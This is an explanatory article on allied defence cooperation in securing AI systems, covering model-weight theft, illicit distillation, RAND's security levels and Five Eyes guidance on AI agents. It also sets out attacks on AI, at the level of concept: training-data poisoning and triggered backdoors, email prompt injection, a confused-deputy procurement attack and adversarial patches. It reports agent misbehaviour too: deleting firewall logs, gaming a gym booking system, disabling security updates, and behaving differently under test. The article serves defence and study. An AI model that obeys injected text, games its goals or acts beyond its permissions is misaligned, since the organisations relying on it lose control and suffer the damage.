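# Cybersecurity of AI systems as a defence priority between allied states

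## What allies mean by securing AI systems

Securing an AI system means preventing outsiders, and sometimes insiders, from stealing it, corrupting it, taking control of it or disabling it. Allies here are countries with a defence treaty or a long-standing intelligence partnership, such as the members of NATO or the Five Eyes (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). They share part of this task because their governments increasingly use the same AI models, which come from a handful of companies and run on the same makes of chip, often in a data centre in another country. A spy who copies such a model in one country, or hides a fault in it, can harm the ministries and armed forces of another.

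Since 2023 these governments have issued joint guidance on the problem, tested models together and signed several agreements. In 2026 they also fell out over the use and testing of American models. Most of the activity concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

### One name for three activities

Officials who speak of "AI security" may mean protecting AI systems from attack, using AI to defend computer networks of every kind, or defending against attackers who use AI. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from the American research organisation RAND, the security company Irregular and others, defines the term to cover all three, along with the containment of AI agents that act against their operators. (An AI agent is a model that uses tools such as a browser, a shell or email to carry out multi-step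 tasks.) That breadth suits a research agenda, but in an agreement between two governments it would leave unclear whether a pledge to cooperate on AI security meant guarding a data centre or exchanging lists of malware.

Protecting AI systems is the subject here, but it overlaps with the other two activities. An AI tool that defends a network has wide permissions on that network, and an attacker who subverts the tool gains them. Attackers who use AI also find flaws faster, including in the software that surrounds the models. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary on the security of AI developers, puts the time between discovering a vulnerability and confirming a way to exploit it at 9.7 months in 2022 and ten hours now. A thief who steals a model with strong hacking skills gains a trade secret and can also use the model to attack other systems.

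### What an attacker can go after

Information-security specialists protect three properties of a system: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody has tampered with it) and availability (it works when people need it). *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies these to AI and argues that they get very unequal attention. Companies protect availability because outages cost them money. Researchers have studied theft a fair amount but tampering much less, although a government that depends on a foreign model should arguably fear tampering most, since its own people did not watch the training.

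The most valuable target is the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can, with enough hardware, run the model without the owner's safeguards and monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the standard work on their theft, draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It cites a reported cost of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4, and an estimate of less than half a cent for a model to process a thousand tokens, or word fragments. GPT-4 is long obsolete, but the gap between the cost of making a model and the cost of using a stolen one explains why a state would go to so much trouble to steal it. RAND counts 38 routes to the weights, ranging from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, suppliers and armed break-in. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these routes somewhere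 in the real world.

An attacker can also copy much of what a model does without obtaining its weights, by sending it a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. This technique, called distillation, is standard and often legitimate. In September 2026 the American cyber-defence agency CISA, the NSA and the FBI issued an advisory on its illegitimate use. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly spread their requests over pools of paid accounts and used resellers, known in the trade as "transfer stations", that hide the customer's country.

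Nothing in that method depends on an American address. An account in Canada or Australia would do as well, which makes customer checks in allied countries part of the defence. The agencies' proposed countermeasures could touch allies too: they advise providers to vary their answers to suspected operators, or to move them to weaker models, without notice. A foreign ministry whose heavy use looked suspicious would then get worse answers and not know it. (That is an inference from the advice; the agencies report no such case.)

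Know-how is even harder to protect than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's work from weights to the techniques that make training efficient. These techniques are found in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and a short conversation can leak one. The experts consulted for the paper worried more about human intelligence gathering, including from staff who talk too freely, than about any other kind of threat.

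In data poisoning, an attacker plants material where a developer will collect it as training data, so that the finished model misbehaves. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it work for the attacker. Subversion usually takes the form of a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen trigger. In their imagined 2028 case, Chinese operatives seed public code repositories, and the resulting coding agent writes exploitable bugs only when it recognises American habits of naming and commenting. British evaluators testing that agent on British code would find nothing wrong. Banerjee and Aarne also report a small real case from 2025, in which a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public repositories, DeepSeek trained its R1 model on it, and users could then get past the model's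 guardrails.

A model in use takes in the user's instructions and the material it is meant to work on as one stream of text, and it has no dependable way of telling them apart. Prompt injection exploits this weakness: an attacker places hostile instructions in something the model will read, and the model follows them instead of the user's. For example, an official might ask an agent to summarise the day's email when one message contains a line telling the agent to forward the whole mailbox to an outside address. A chatbot without tools could at worst write a bad summary, but an agent with permission to send mail could forward the mailbox without the attacker having broken into anything. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked rules for agents' permissions third in importance among the priorities they considered. An agent can also exceed its permissions without an outside attacker,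 a possibility that ordinary network defence does not account for.

AI systems also depend on chips and data centres. An attacker may alter equipment before delivery, corrupt a software library the model depends on, or recruit someone at the firm that maintains the cooling. RAND mentions a USB cable on sale for $180 that gives full remote control of a device, and its advice for the middle security levels covers the whole supply chain, including air conditioners. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even weak attackers could poison open-source components, while tampering with hardware takes physical access or connections in manufacturing that few groups outside governments have. Two technical defences recur in allied plans: confidential computing, which shields data while a chip is processing it, and attestation, in which the chip provides cryptographic proof of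 which software it is running.

### The poisoning study of October 2025

Until recently, researchers assumed that to poison a model's training data, an attacker had to control a fixed share of it, say 0.1 per cent. Larger models train on more data, so an attacker would have to corrupt more of it, and the largest models would be the hardest to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, the British government's testing body, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), the American developer Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute in London and two universities. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the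 two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, making eight combinations of model size and data. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data for each combination and repeated every run with three random seeds, producing 72 models in all.

Each poisoned document began with up to a thousand characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to teach a model to produce gibberish after the trigger. To test this, the team compared the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how improbable text is, with and without the trigger. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

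The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. A person could write 250 web pages in a few weeks, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens. Under the old assumption of 0.1 per cent, an attack on that model would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

In further experiments, the team resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and added a backdoor that switches its output from English to German. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data. The team then poisoned the later training stage in which a model learns to refuse harmful requests, using Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, so that the models would comply whenever the trigger was present. The outcome again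 depended on the number of poisoned examples. Without the trigger, the Llama models still refused harmful requests, so they would have passed an ordinary safety test.

The implications for a defence ministry are less clear. Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison models of any size, but the experiments stop at 13 billion parameters, well below the size of frontier models. The main experiment trained models to produce gibberish, which is about the easiest misbehaviour to teach and to notice. Nobody has shown that 250 documents would produce an agent that writes subtly insecure code for one country's navy. Continued training on clean data also weakened the German backdoor, though slowly and unevenly. The study does show that a larger training dataset gave no protection at the sizes tested. It is also a fair example of allied work on the problem,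 with a British government institute and an American company as joint investigators.

### RAND's five security levels

Developers and governments still describe security against theft using terms from RAND's 2024 report, which defines five security levels by the kind of attacker a system should be able to withstand.

| Level | Attacks that the system should withstand | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
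| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, or mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professional attacks of moderate effort | Individual professional hackers; strong groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Leading criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, able to mount over 100 such operations a year |
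| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest cyber powers | The most capable states, in a handful of cases |

The steps between security levels are large. In the definitions that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint, the attacker at level 2 is roughly one skilled person with several weeks and up to $10,000. At level 3 it is ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or a senior researcher who already has access. RAND's experts scored how feasible each of the 38 attack routes was for each class of attacker, and RAND then assigned each protective measure to the lowest level at which the attack it blocks becomes feasible. Level 2 requires a company to keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems. Level 3 cuts the number of people with access and requires the rest to work through software that resists copying. Level 4 adds hardware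 that limits how fast data can leave the store, which works because the weights are so large. At one megabyte a second, one terabyte would take more than eleven days to transfer.

The experts RAND consulted agreed fairly well about weak attackers but poorly about states. Several said that most of the sophisticated state operations they knew of had never become public, so the upper levels may well understate the threat. The levels also cover only theft. RAND excluded poisoning and most prompt injection, and Banerjee and Aarne know of no equivalent scale for tampering. A government therefore cannot judge whether a model is free of backdoors from the fact that its supplier meets level 3.

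*Closing the AI Security Gap*, the latest assessment, places frontier companies at about level 3, with a few measures from level 4. Anthropic, for example, permits only approved programs to run and limits outgoing bandwidth, though it enforces the bandwidth limit in the network, while level 4 requires enforcement in hardware. In *Security*, an undated talk that the research organisation FAR.AI has put online, the speaker guessed that most laboratories were just finishing level 2 and moving to level 3. Both estimates are individuals' judgements, not audits, and events in 2026 cast some doubt on the higher one. In April, on the day Anthropic began the limited release of its Mythos Preview model, an unauthorised group reached the model through access the company had given a contractor.

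Nobody claims to have reached level 5, and according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice falls short of it. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, only in May 2026. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, writing about know-how, doubt that companies can reach the top two levels without government help, because some of the measures (state-style vetting of staff, shielded facilities, limits on researchers' travel) are beyond what a company can normally arrange.

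Not all developers aim that high either. Google DeepMind's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), recommends only level 2 for a model that could greatly assist cyberattacks. The company acknowledges that well-resourced states might want such a model, but argues that society can adapt and that stricter security would hold back innovation too much. For a model that automates AI research, it recommends level 4, provided that the whole industry does the same. A company may reasonably strike that balance. An allied ministry that uses the same model for its own work would bear part of the loss if the model were stolen and would probably weigh that risk differently, but it has no part in the company's decision.

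### Why allies came to share the problem

Military and intelligence agencies came to depend on AI early. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the potential value of the American defence department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion between August 2022 and August 2023, and their number from 254 to 657. Uses included intelligence analysis, logistics and strategic planning. They also cite a survey in which 64 per cent of federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. Allied forces plan operations together and share intelligence assessments. If one ally's model has been subverted so that it consistently understates an adversary's strength, other allies receive the error in the assessments, and their analysts may never learn that a model helped produce them.

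The systems behind this work are mostly civilian. Private companies own the frontier models, and both models and ministries depend on commercial cloud services, power and telecommunications. Gekker and colleagues note that the United States has made no clear commitment about how it would respond to an attack on these companies' AI assets. Their experts ranked a national deterrence strategy first in importance on a list that came out of a workshop with 14 participants. The paper discloses that Irregular sells some of the services the agenda recommends. The strategy they sketch concerns attacks on American systems and American intellectual property. They do not address whether it would cover the theft of an American model from a data centre in Norway, which an ally would want to know.

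Those companies are also concentrated in the United States. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that all of the world's most advanced AI companies were there at the end of 2024. Its more recent figures put the best Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, and American computing power for AI at roughly 16 times China's. An ally that wants the strongest model must therefore get it from an American company under American law, as the American export order of June 2026 on Anthropic's models showed. Otherwise, it could download a Chinese model for free and worry about tampering, or use a weaker model. The concentration also simplifies an adversary's planning, because a successful operation against one company reaches every government that uses its product.

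AI models are also rapidly getting better at cyberattacks. UK AISI tests how far models can carry out cyber operations on their own, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports the British government's assessment that capability on benchmark tasks now doubles at least every four months, compared with every eight months previously. At the new rate, capability grows at least eightfold in a year, compared with 2.8 times at the old rate, so it may change greatly while two governments spend a year negotiating an agreement. Benchmark tasks are not live networks with people watching them, so the figures are a better measure of what models can do than of the danger to any one ministry. Still, allied governments had usually based their security plans on much slower change.

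### What sharing a model costs, and what it gains

An invented example makes the trade-off easier to see. Suppose that several states each hold a copy of one model's weights, that each holder has a 5 per cent chance of a breach in any year, and that the breaches are independent of one another. The secret survives the year only if every holder escapes. With *p* for each holder's chance of a breach and *n* for the number of holders, the chance of at least one breach is

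1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

which comes to 5 per cent for one holder, 9.75 per cent for two and about 22.6 per cent for five. Over three years the five holders would face a chance of about 54 per cent. To bring the group's yearly risk back down to the 5 per cent that a single holder faced, each of the five would have to cut its own risk to about 1 per cent.

In practice, some holders are less secure than others, and their risks can be linked. If four holders each had a 1 per cent risk of a breach and the fifth had 10 per cent, the chance of at least one breach would be about 13.5 per cent, compared with just under 4 per cent without the fifth. A competent spy would look for the fifth holder. If all five relied on the same flawed supplier, their breaches would tend to happen together, and the chance of at least one would be lower than the formula gives. RAND's advice to keep few copies follows from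 this reasoning, and RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies" among the routes to theft.

But a state with its own copy can run the model on a closed military network and keep using it during a dispute with the supplier's government. Allies can also warn each other of attacks. By the same formula, allies gain from sharing the work of testing. If each team had a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden backdoor (another invented figure), five teams working independently would have about an 83 per cent chance between them. The teams would need different methods, languages and test material, because five teams with the same toolkit would perform more like one team.

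Testing seldom requires a copy of the weights. Under pre-release access, a developer lets a government body examine a model before its release. The body can send questions to the model on the developer's own machines, so the developer remains the only holder of the weights. Every extra account adds some risk, as the contractor's access to Mythos Preview showed, but the developer can cut off a person who misuses an account, whereas nobody can recall stolen weights. For most allied purposes, the case for sharing access and findings is therefore much stronger than the case for sharing the model.

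### The documents allies sign

A memorandum of understanding, or MoU, is a written agreement between governments or agencies that normally creates no legal obligation. Officials can draft one in weeks, no parliament has to approve it, and either side can let it lapse. An information-security agreement is narrower: two states promise to protect each other's classified information to matching standards. They agree on how their classification levels correspond, who may read the material, how to store it and whether it may go to a third country. The agreement does not oblige either state to share anything. A treaty binds its parties under international law and usually needs ratification at home. The categories overlap, since many information-security agreements are also binding in international law. Lawyers look at a document's wording to determine its legal force because its title is a poor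 guide.

None of these documents can by itself give one government access to another country's frontier model, because the model belongs to a company. The company has to agree, or a government with power over it has to compel it.

Civilian ministries sign many of the AI agreements. UK AISI belongs to Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the Department of Commerce. As civilian bodies, they can hire from the industry, publish what they find and talk to companies that would be wary of an intelligence service. But an MoU between a science ministry and a commerce department does not provide for sharing classified material. If their testers found that a model could break into a weapons network, they would need an information-security agreement and colleagues with the right clearances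 before they could share the details.

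## Five Eyes guidance on AI security, 2023–2026

Allies can also cooperate without signing an agreement. Since November 2023 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes have published joint advice on AI that anyone may download and share. In Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand the agency belongs to the national signals-intelligence service; Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), for example, is part of GCHQ. The United States takes part through the civilian agency CISA, the NSA and often the FBI. The joint publications consist mostly of practical instructions for companies and ministries whose staff may not have security clearances. The agencies exchange sensitive reporting through other channels.

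### From secure development to power plants

The NCSC led the first document in the series, *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, and wrote it with CISA. The NCSC dated the release 27 November 2023, while CISA (2023) dated its own announcement a day earlier. The British announcement, *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, lists signatories from 18 countries, including France, Germany, Japan, Israel, Nigeria and Chile, so the series began with a much wider membership than the Five Eyes. Seventeen outside organisations contributed, including RAND and some of the firms that the advice addresses, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

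The guidelines cover four stages of an AI system's life: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. Most importantly, users seldom see enough of a system, or know enough about it, to judge its risks, so the agencies want the provider to take responsibility for the security of everyone further down the supply chain and to tell users about any risk it cannot remove.

Much of the rest is ordinary software security applied to AI. An organisation that imports a model should treat the file as untrusted code and open it in isolation. As soon as training ends, a developer should compute a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, so that customers can check their copies. This protects against tampering after training but not against poisoned training data, because the backdoor is already in the weights when the developer computes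 the hash.

On 15 April 2024 seven agencies from the five countries published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (NSA, 2024), which addresses organisations that run somebody else's model on their own premises or in a private cloud. In its press release the NSA (2024) named the intended readers as defence contractors and owners of national-security systems. The guidance adds detailed advice on protecting model weights, including keeping them in a separate, highly restricted enclave and requiring two people to act together to gain access. It also advises buyers to require a threat model from the developer (an account of who might attack the system and how), write security requirements into the contract, inspect an imported model in a secure zone before it enters the network, and repeat the full evaluation whenever the model changes.

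The agencies' guidance does not cover organisations that only use an AI system that someone else has deployed. This excludes a ministry that queries a model on the developer's own servers, the usual way to use a closed frontier model. Such a ministry holds no model weights to protect and must rely on the developer for most of the measures the guidance recommends.

The NSA (2025) and its partners followed with advice on data security on 22 May 2025. It covered three risks: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and drift, in which the data a system processes in use gradually diverges from its training data. They recommended digitally signing trusted versions of a dataset, recording where the data came from, and using trusted infrastructure. Canada did not sign, and the NSA gave no reason in its announcement.

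The poisoning study of October 2025 strengthened the argument for keeping such records by showing how few bad documents an attack may need. A ministry can keep good records for a dataset it assembles itself, but this will be far harder for a frontier developer that collects text from much of the public web.

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the fourth document in the series, covers the computers that run physical processes such as dams, wastewater plants and traffic systems. Nine agencies from the Five Eyes countries, Germany and the Netherlands jointly published it on 3 December. Under its four principles, operators should understand AI, consider whether a plant has a good reason to use it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes.

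CISA and its partners say that predictive models typically work close to the machines, while language models belong in the business offices, perhaps working on data exported from the plant. Several of the dangers they list don't require an attacker. A model can lose accuracy when the plant changes its production process, false alarms can distract operators, and staff who rely on the model can forget how to run the equipment by hand. Armed forces stationed in an allied country use its power and water, so they have an interest in how well the operators of those services follow this advice.

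The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's signals-intelligence and cyber security agency, published a parallel paper on AI supply chains, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*. Its partners were a different group again: Canada, New Zealand, Britain, the NSA, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The ASD revised the paper in March 2026, adding advice to quarantine and test AI data before internal use and to check that models perform as expected.

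### The guidance on AI agents

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026, co-written with CISA, the NSA, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and the national cyber security centres of New Zealand and Britain. CISA (2026) named the same partners in its own notice that day. The FBI, which had signed the four earlier documents in the series, was not among them.

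The agencies give their bluntest advice in the introduction. They say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Yet on the same page they observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, supporting "mission-critical capabilities". Mission-critical tasks are hardly low-risk, so some of the defence use the agencies describe already goes against their advice.

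They sort the dangers into five categories and illustrate each with an invented scenario.

| Category of risk | What goes wrong | The agencies' scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs, or an attacker acts under its identity | An attacker gets a procurement agent to change contracts and approve payments |
| Design and configuration | The organisation sets the system up badly, for instance by checking permissions only at the start | A customer-support agent relies on stored approvals, and an attacker moves from it to billing and refunds |
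| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, misleads people or obeys a hostile instruction | An insider asks an agent to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent deletes them |
| Structural | Faults spread between connected agents and tools | Agents replan until computing resources run short, then accept each other's invented outputs as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish which component caused an action | Several agents mishandle a payment, and scattered logs hide where the error began |

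The categories overlap, as the agencies' scenarios show. The agent that deleted the firewall logs could do so only because it had write access to the whole file system, so the deletion was both a privilege problem and a behavioural one.

GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a minor incident that came to light in August 2026. An AI assistant altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. Its user had wanted the classes but had not approved those methods. Specialists call this specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its stated goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose. The agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that switches off security updates because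 they require a restart.

The recommendations are arranged by stage (design, development, deployment, operation) and by who should act on them. Most would limit what an agent can do when something goes wrong. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, the least access its task requires, and credentials that expire when the job ends. It should never be able to change its own permissions or write to the logs that record its actions. People should approve actions that could have serious consequences or would be hard to undo, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. An organisation should start with a narrow task and widen the agent's freedom only as evidence accumulates.

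That caution partly reflects the weakness of current testing. Evaluations may give different results after slight changes in wording, and they only partly capture real conditions. The agencies conclude that such gaps can make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security. They also warn that an agent may behave differently during a test. A good test result therefore cannot replace tight permissions, which limit the damage from flaws that testers miss.

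### How the procurement agent fails

To illustrate privilege risk, the agencies describe an organisation that wants an agent to handle procurement approvals and vendor correspondence. To avoid delays, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents come to rely on the agent's outputs. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's privileges. The attacker alters contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

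The agencies list their safeguards separately from the scenario, but it is possible to match the two step by step.

The failure is easiest to stop when access is first granted. Under the rule of least privilege, no single agent would have all these powers. One agent could read contracts and draft emails, while another could prepare payments but not approve them. If credentials expired after each job, an attacker who arrived months later would find little to use. Strictly, the agencies' advice rules out the original agent altogether, because approving payments is not a low-risk task.

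When other agents begin to trust the procurement agent, the receiving system should compare any claimed invoice or contract change with an independent record before acting on it. It should also apply security controls at every handoff. Otherwise, a second agent's approval adds little protection, because that agent has also come to trust the first.

The safeguard against the compromised tool is a list of approved tools and versions, which the organisation verifies regularly. This would block an unknown tool or a modified version that failed verification. It would work less well if an attacker corrupted the supplier's own update and the organisation unknowingly approved it. Isolating the tool from the payment system would still limit the damage.

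The attacker's crafted requests are harder to stop. They are a confused deputy attack, in which someone with few powers gets a trusted program with greater powers to act for them. Checking the agent's identity does not help, since the agent is genuine and its cryptographic keys are valid. The system must also establish who started the request and whether that person or tool may ask for a payment. The agencies recommend checking authorisation for every request through a central policy system. That system could refuse the payment if its rules covered the origin of the request as well as the agent making it.

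Human approval is the last safeguard before a payment is made. It can work even when every earlier safeguard has failed, provided that the approver checks the payment against something other than the agent's own account of it. But it uses up much of the labour that the organisation hoped to save, and an official who faces hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them. Requiring approval only above a threshold reduces the workload but lets an attacker split a theft into smaller payments. With a hypothetical threshold of $10,000, an attacker could send 100 payments of $9,900 and collect $990,000 without anyone's approval. A daily limit on the total would close that gap. The agencies recommend rate limits, though mainly to interrupt long-running tasks.

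After the payment, the organisation can restore an earlier version of a contract, but it may never recover the money. Protected logs and independent monitoring can only shorten the attack at that point. A log of which tool supplied each instruction would help investigators recognise that the agent's actions only appeared legitimate. But the agencies caution that detection software tuned to normal behaviour may miss an attacker who uses a trusted identity.

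A single compromise could affect two allied ministries that use the same agent and tool. The agencies advise organisations to share actionable intelligence with trusted partners, and a quick warning from the first ministry affected could protect the second. They let organisations decide how quickly to warn each other and what to disclose.

### The leaders' statement of June 2026

Seven weeks later, leaders from the same six agencies addressed company boards and executives in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (Five Eyes cyber security agencies, 2026), dated 22 June. They warned that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years", and expected frontier models to exceed what industry anticipated in both attack and defence.

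They asked leaders to take five actions:

1. Reduce the attack surface by limiting unnecessary access and disconnecting systems that need not be exposed.
2. Apply security patches faster.
3. Deal with legacy systems that no longer receive support.
4. Strengthen controls on identity and access.
5. Prepare for incidents in advance, including by testing response plans.

The leaders acknowledged that none of this was new, but organisations now had less time to act. If attackers can exploit a flaw within hours of its discovery, an organisation that patches once a month leaves itself exposed for most of that month.

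The statement is mainly about attackers who use AI against networks of every kind, including those that hold weights, agents and training data.

The public evidence behind the warning is thin. The agencies published no measurements with it and, as CyberScoop noted, did not specifically cite secret or classified sources. They said that the timeline was months but did not say when advanced hacking capabilities would become broadly available. CyberScoop took them to mean within the year. UK AISI's tests of cyber capability are consistent with the warning, but a ministry cannot use them to determine how soon its own assumptions will fail.

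The leaders also urged organisations to build AI into their security operations, because adversaries already use it. This is compatible with the advice in May to confine agents to low-risk tasks if the AI tool only flags suspicious activity for a person to examine. But a tool that patches servers or cuts off users by itself needs the kind of access that the agencies had just warned against, and the statement gives no rule for when the gain in speed justifies that access.

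### A baseline that nobody checks

Joint guidance is useful partly because it is easy to produce and share. A supplier that sells to five governments can work from one set of expectations instead of five, and a small country's ministry gets advice that the NSA and GCHQ helped to write. The agencies can recommend short-lived credentials or protected logs while revealing little or no secret information. Countries outside the group can use the same text, and the changing lists of signatories show that others can easily join.

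The documents are not binding. The NCSC and its partners issued the 2023 guidelines "as is" and disclaimed liability for harm from their use, except as required by law. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors also disclaimed liability in May 2026. Neither document provides for inspections or certificates, so an allied government cannot use the guidance itself to verify a supplier's claim to follow it.

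Vague wording also makes some of the guidance hard to enforce. In 2023 the agencies told providers to place "appropriate restrictions" on what an AI component could do, and almost any supplier could claim to have done that. Some of the 2026 recommendations are easier to check. For example, an auditor can find out whether an agent's credentials expire or whether it can alter its own logs. A ministry could enforce those requirements by copying them into a contract and reserving the right to inspect. In 2024 the NSA and its partners advised buyers to consider security requirements in contracts for AI products, but each buyer still has to act on that advice.

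Official rules and standards show a few modest signs of uptake. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* refers readers to the 2023 guidelines. In May 2026 the six agencies listed the British code as further reading, along with baseline security requirements for AI from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. These references connect the guidance to more formal documents but do not oblige suppliers to comply. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was still urging organisations to review the guidance on agents. None of this shows that a government has refused to buy from a supplier that ignored the advice. Neither the 2023 guidelines nor the 2026 guidance on agents contains a request for organisations to report whether they follow it.

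## Allied military research on AI under attack

The cyber security agencies can only recommend defences that already exist. Many of the defences needed for self-driving vehicles and sensors that identify targets have not been developed yet, and allied defence ministries are working on them together. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada announced a research agreement in September 2024. AUKUS, the defence partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, has run field trials since 2023.

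### The agreement of September 2024

The lead organisations are DARPA, the US defence department's agency for high-risk research; Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl); and Defence Research and Development Canada (DRDC). DARPA (2024) described the arrangement as its first trilateral project. The work covers AI, cyber security, systems that keep working when damaged, and the "information domain", where the partners want to detect attacks on the information that people and armed forces rely on. The UK government's *UK, US and Canada to collaborate on cybersecurity and AI research* also lists teamwork between people and AI, including military medical triage.

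The partners intend to build on programmes that one of them already runs, to avoid paying for the same research three times. Officials from the three governments began planning joint work at a DARPA symposium in the summer of 2024. Neither announcement includes a budget or lists any work that one state will leave to another, so outsiders cannot tell how much duplication the agreement has removed. DRDC's head said the agreement would "potentially enable" many joint projects, which suggests that the partners had yet to choose most of them.

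Both announcements name one programme already under way, Cyber Agents for Security Testing and Learning Environments (CASTLE). When it launched CASTLE, DARPA (2022) said that organisations scanned their networks too rarely and paid for security assessments that often gave them little to act on. It asked researchers to build realistic simulated networks and train AI agents in them to counter advanced persistent threats, which are skilled intruders, often working for a state, who break into networks quietly and stay there.

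Defence ministries would not train an agent on a live network, where a wrong guess could cut off a headquarters. In a simulation, the agent can disconnect the wrong computer, see the intruder carry on, and try again. But the agent learns to beat the intruders its designers thought of, and the 2024 announcements do not include results for CASTLE's agents against any others.

CASTLE uses AI to defend computers. The agreement also covers protecting AI itself, and aims to build systems that stay trustworthy under attack by skilled, well-resourced adversaries. These are roughly the attackers that RAND's top two security levels are meant to stop. CASTLE's own agents need such protection too, because an attacker who can make ordinary traffic look hostile could get an agent to shut down its own side's network.

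### How to mislead a machine that sees

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (2025) lists three ways to attack military AI: poisoning its training data, stealing the model, and using "adversarial patches", physical patterns that make a system misread what its camera sees. The patches exploit how a detector adds up evidence.

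Take an invented detector that gives each of 10,000 pixels a brightness from 0 to 1, multiplies each brightness by a weight and sums the results. If the total passes a threshold, the detector reports a tank. Suppose the weights average 0.01 in size. An attacker who knows them can darken every pixel that counts towards "tank" by 0.02 and brighten every pixel that counts against it by the same amount. A person would hardly notice, but the total falls by

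10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2

which may be enough to make the tank disappear. Real detectors are more complicated than a weighted sum, but small changes can add up in them in a similar way.

On a battlefield, the attacker usually cannot edit the camera's picture but can stick a patch on the tank. If the patch fills 4 per cent of a 10,000-pixel image, 400 pixels must produce the effect otherwise spread over all 10,000, so each must change by 0.5 on average, half the full range. That makes the patch conspicuous, and it must keep working as the camera moves, the light changes and mud covers part of it. The attacker will also seldom know the model's weights.

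Laboratory results may exaggerate the danger of attacks on military AI. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), most demonstrations have taken place where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model. Laboratory results can also understate the danger, because an enemy may combine methods that researchers test one at a time. For example, an enemy might jam a vehicle's satellite navigation to make it depend on its camera, and then deceive the camera. Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who manages the DARPA programme on this problem, said that nobody had fully explored such combinations.

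Bad weather and unfamiliar terrain also cause errors, and DARPA's *SABER* says that much existing work on robustness deals with such natural changes. A system that copes with them on average may still fail against an enemy who searches for the condition it handles worst.

### GARD and SABER

DARPA's earlier GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) looked for defences against deliberately misleading inputs. SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), announced in March 2025, is meant to find out how vulnerable military systems are in realistic conditions. Bastian said there was no mature way to assess deployed battlefield AI. SABER is supposed to provide one by building a model red team, a group authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does.

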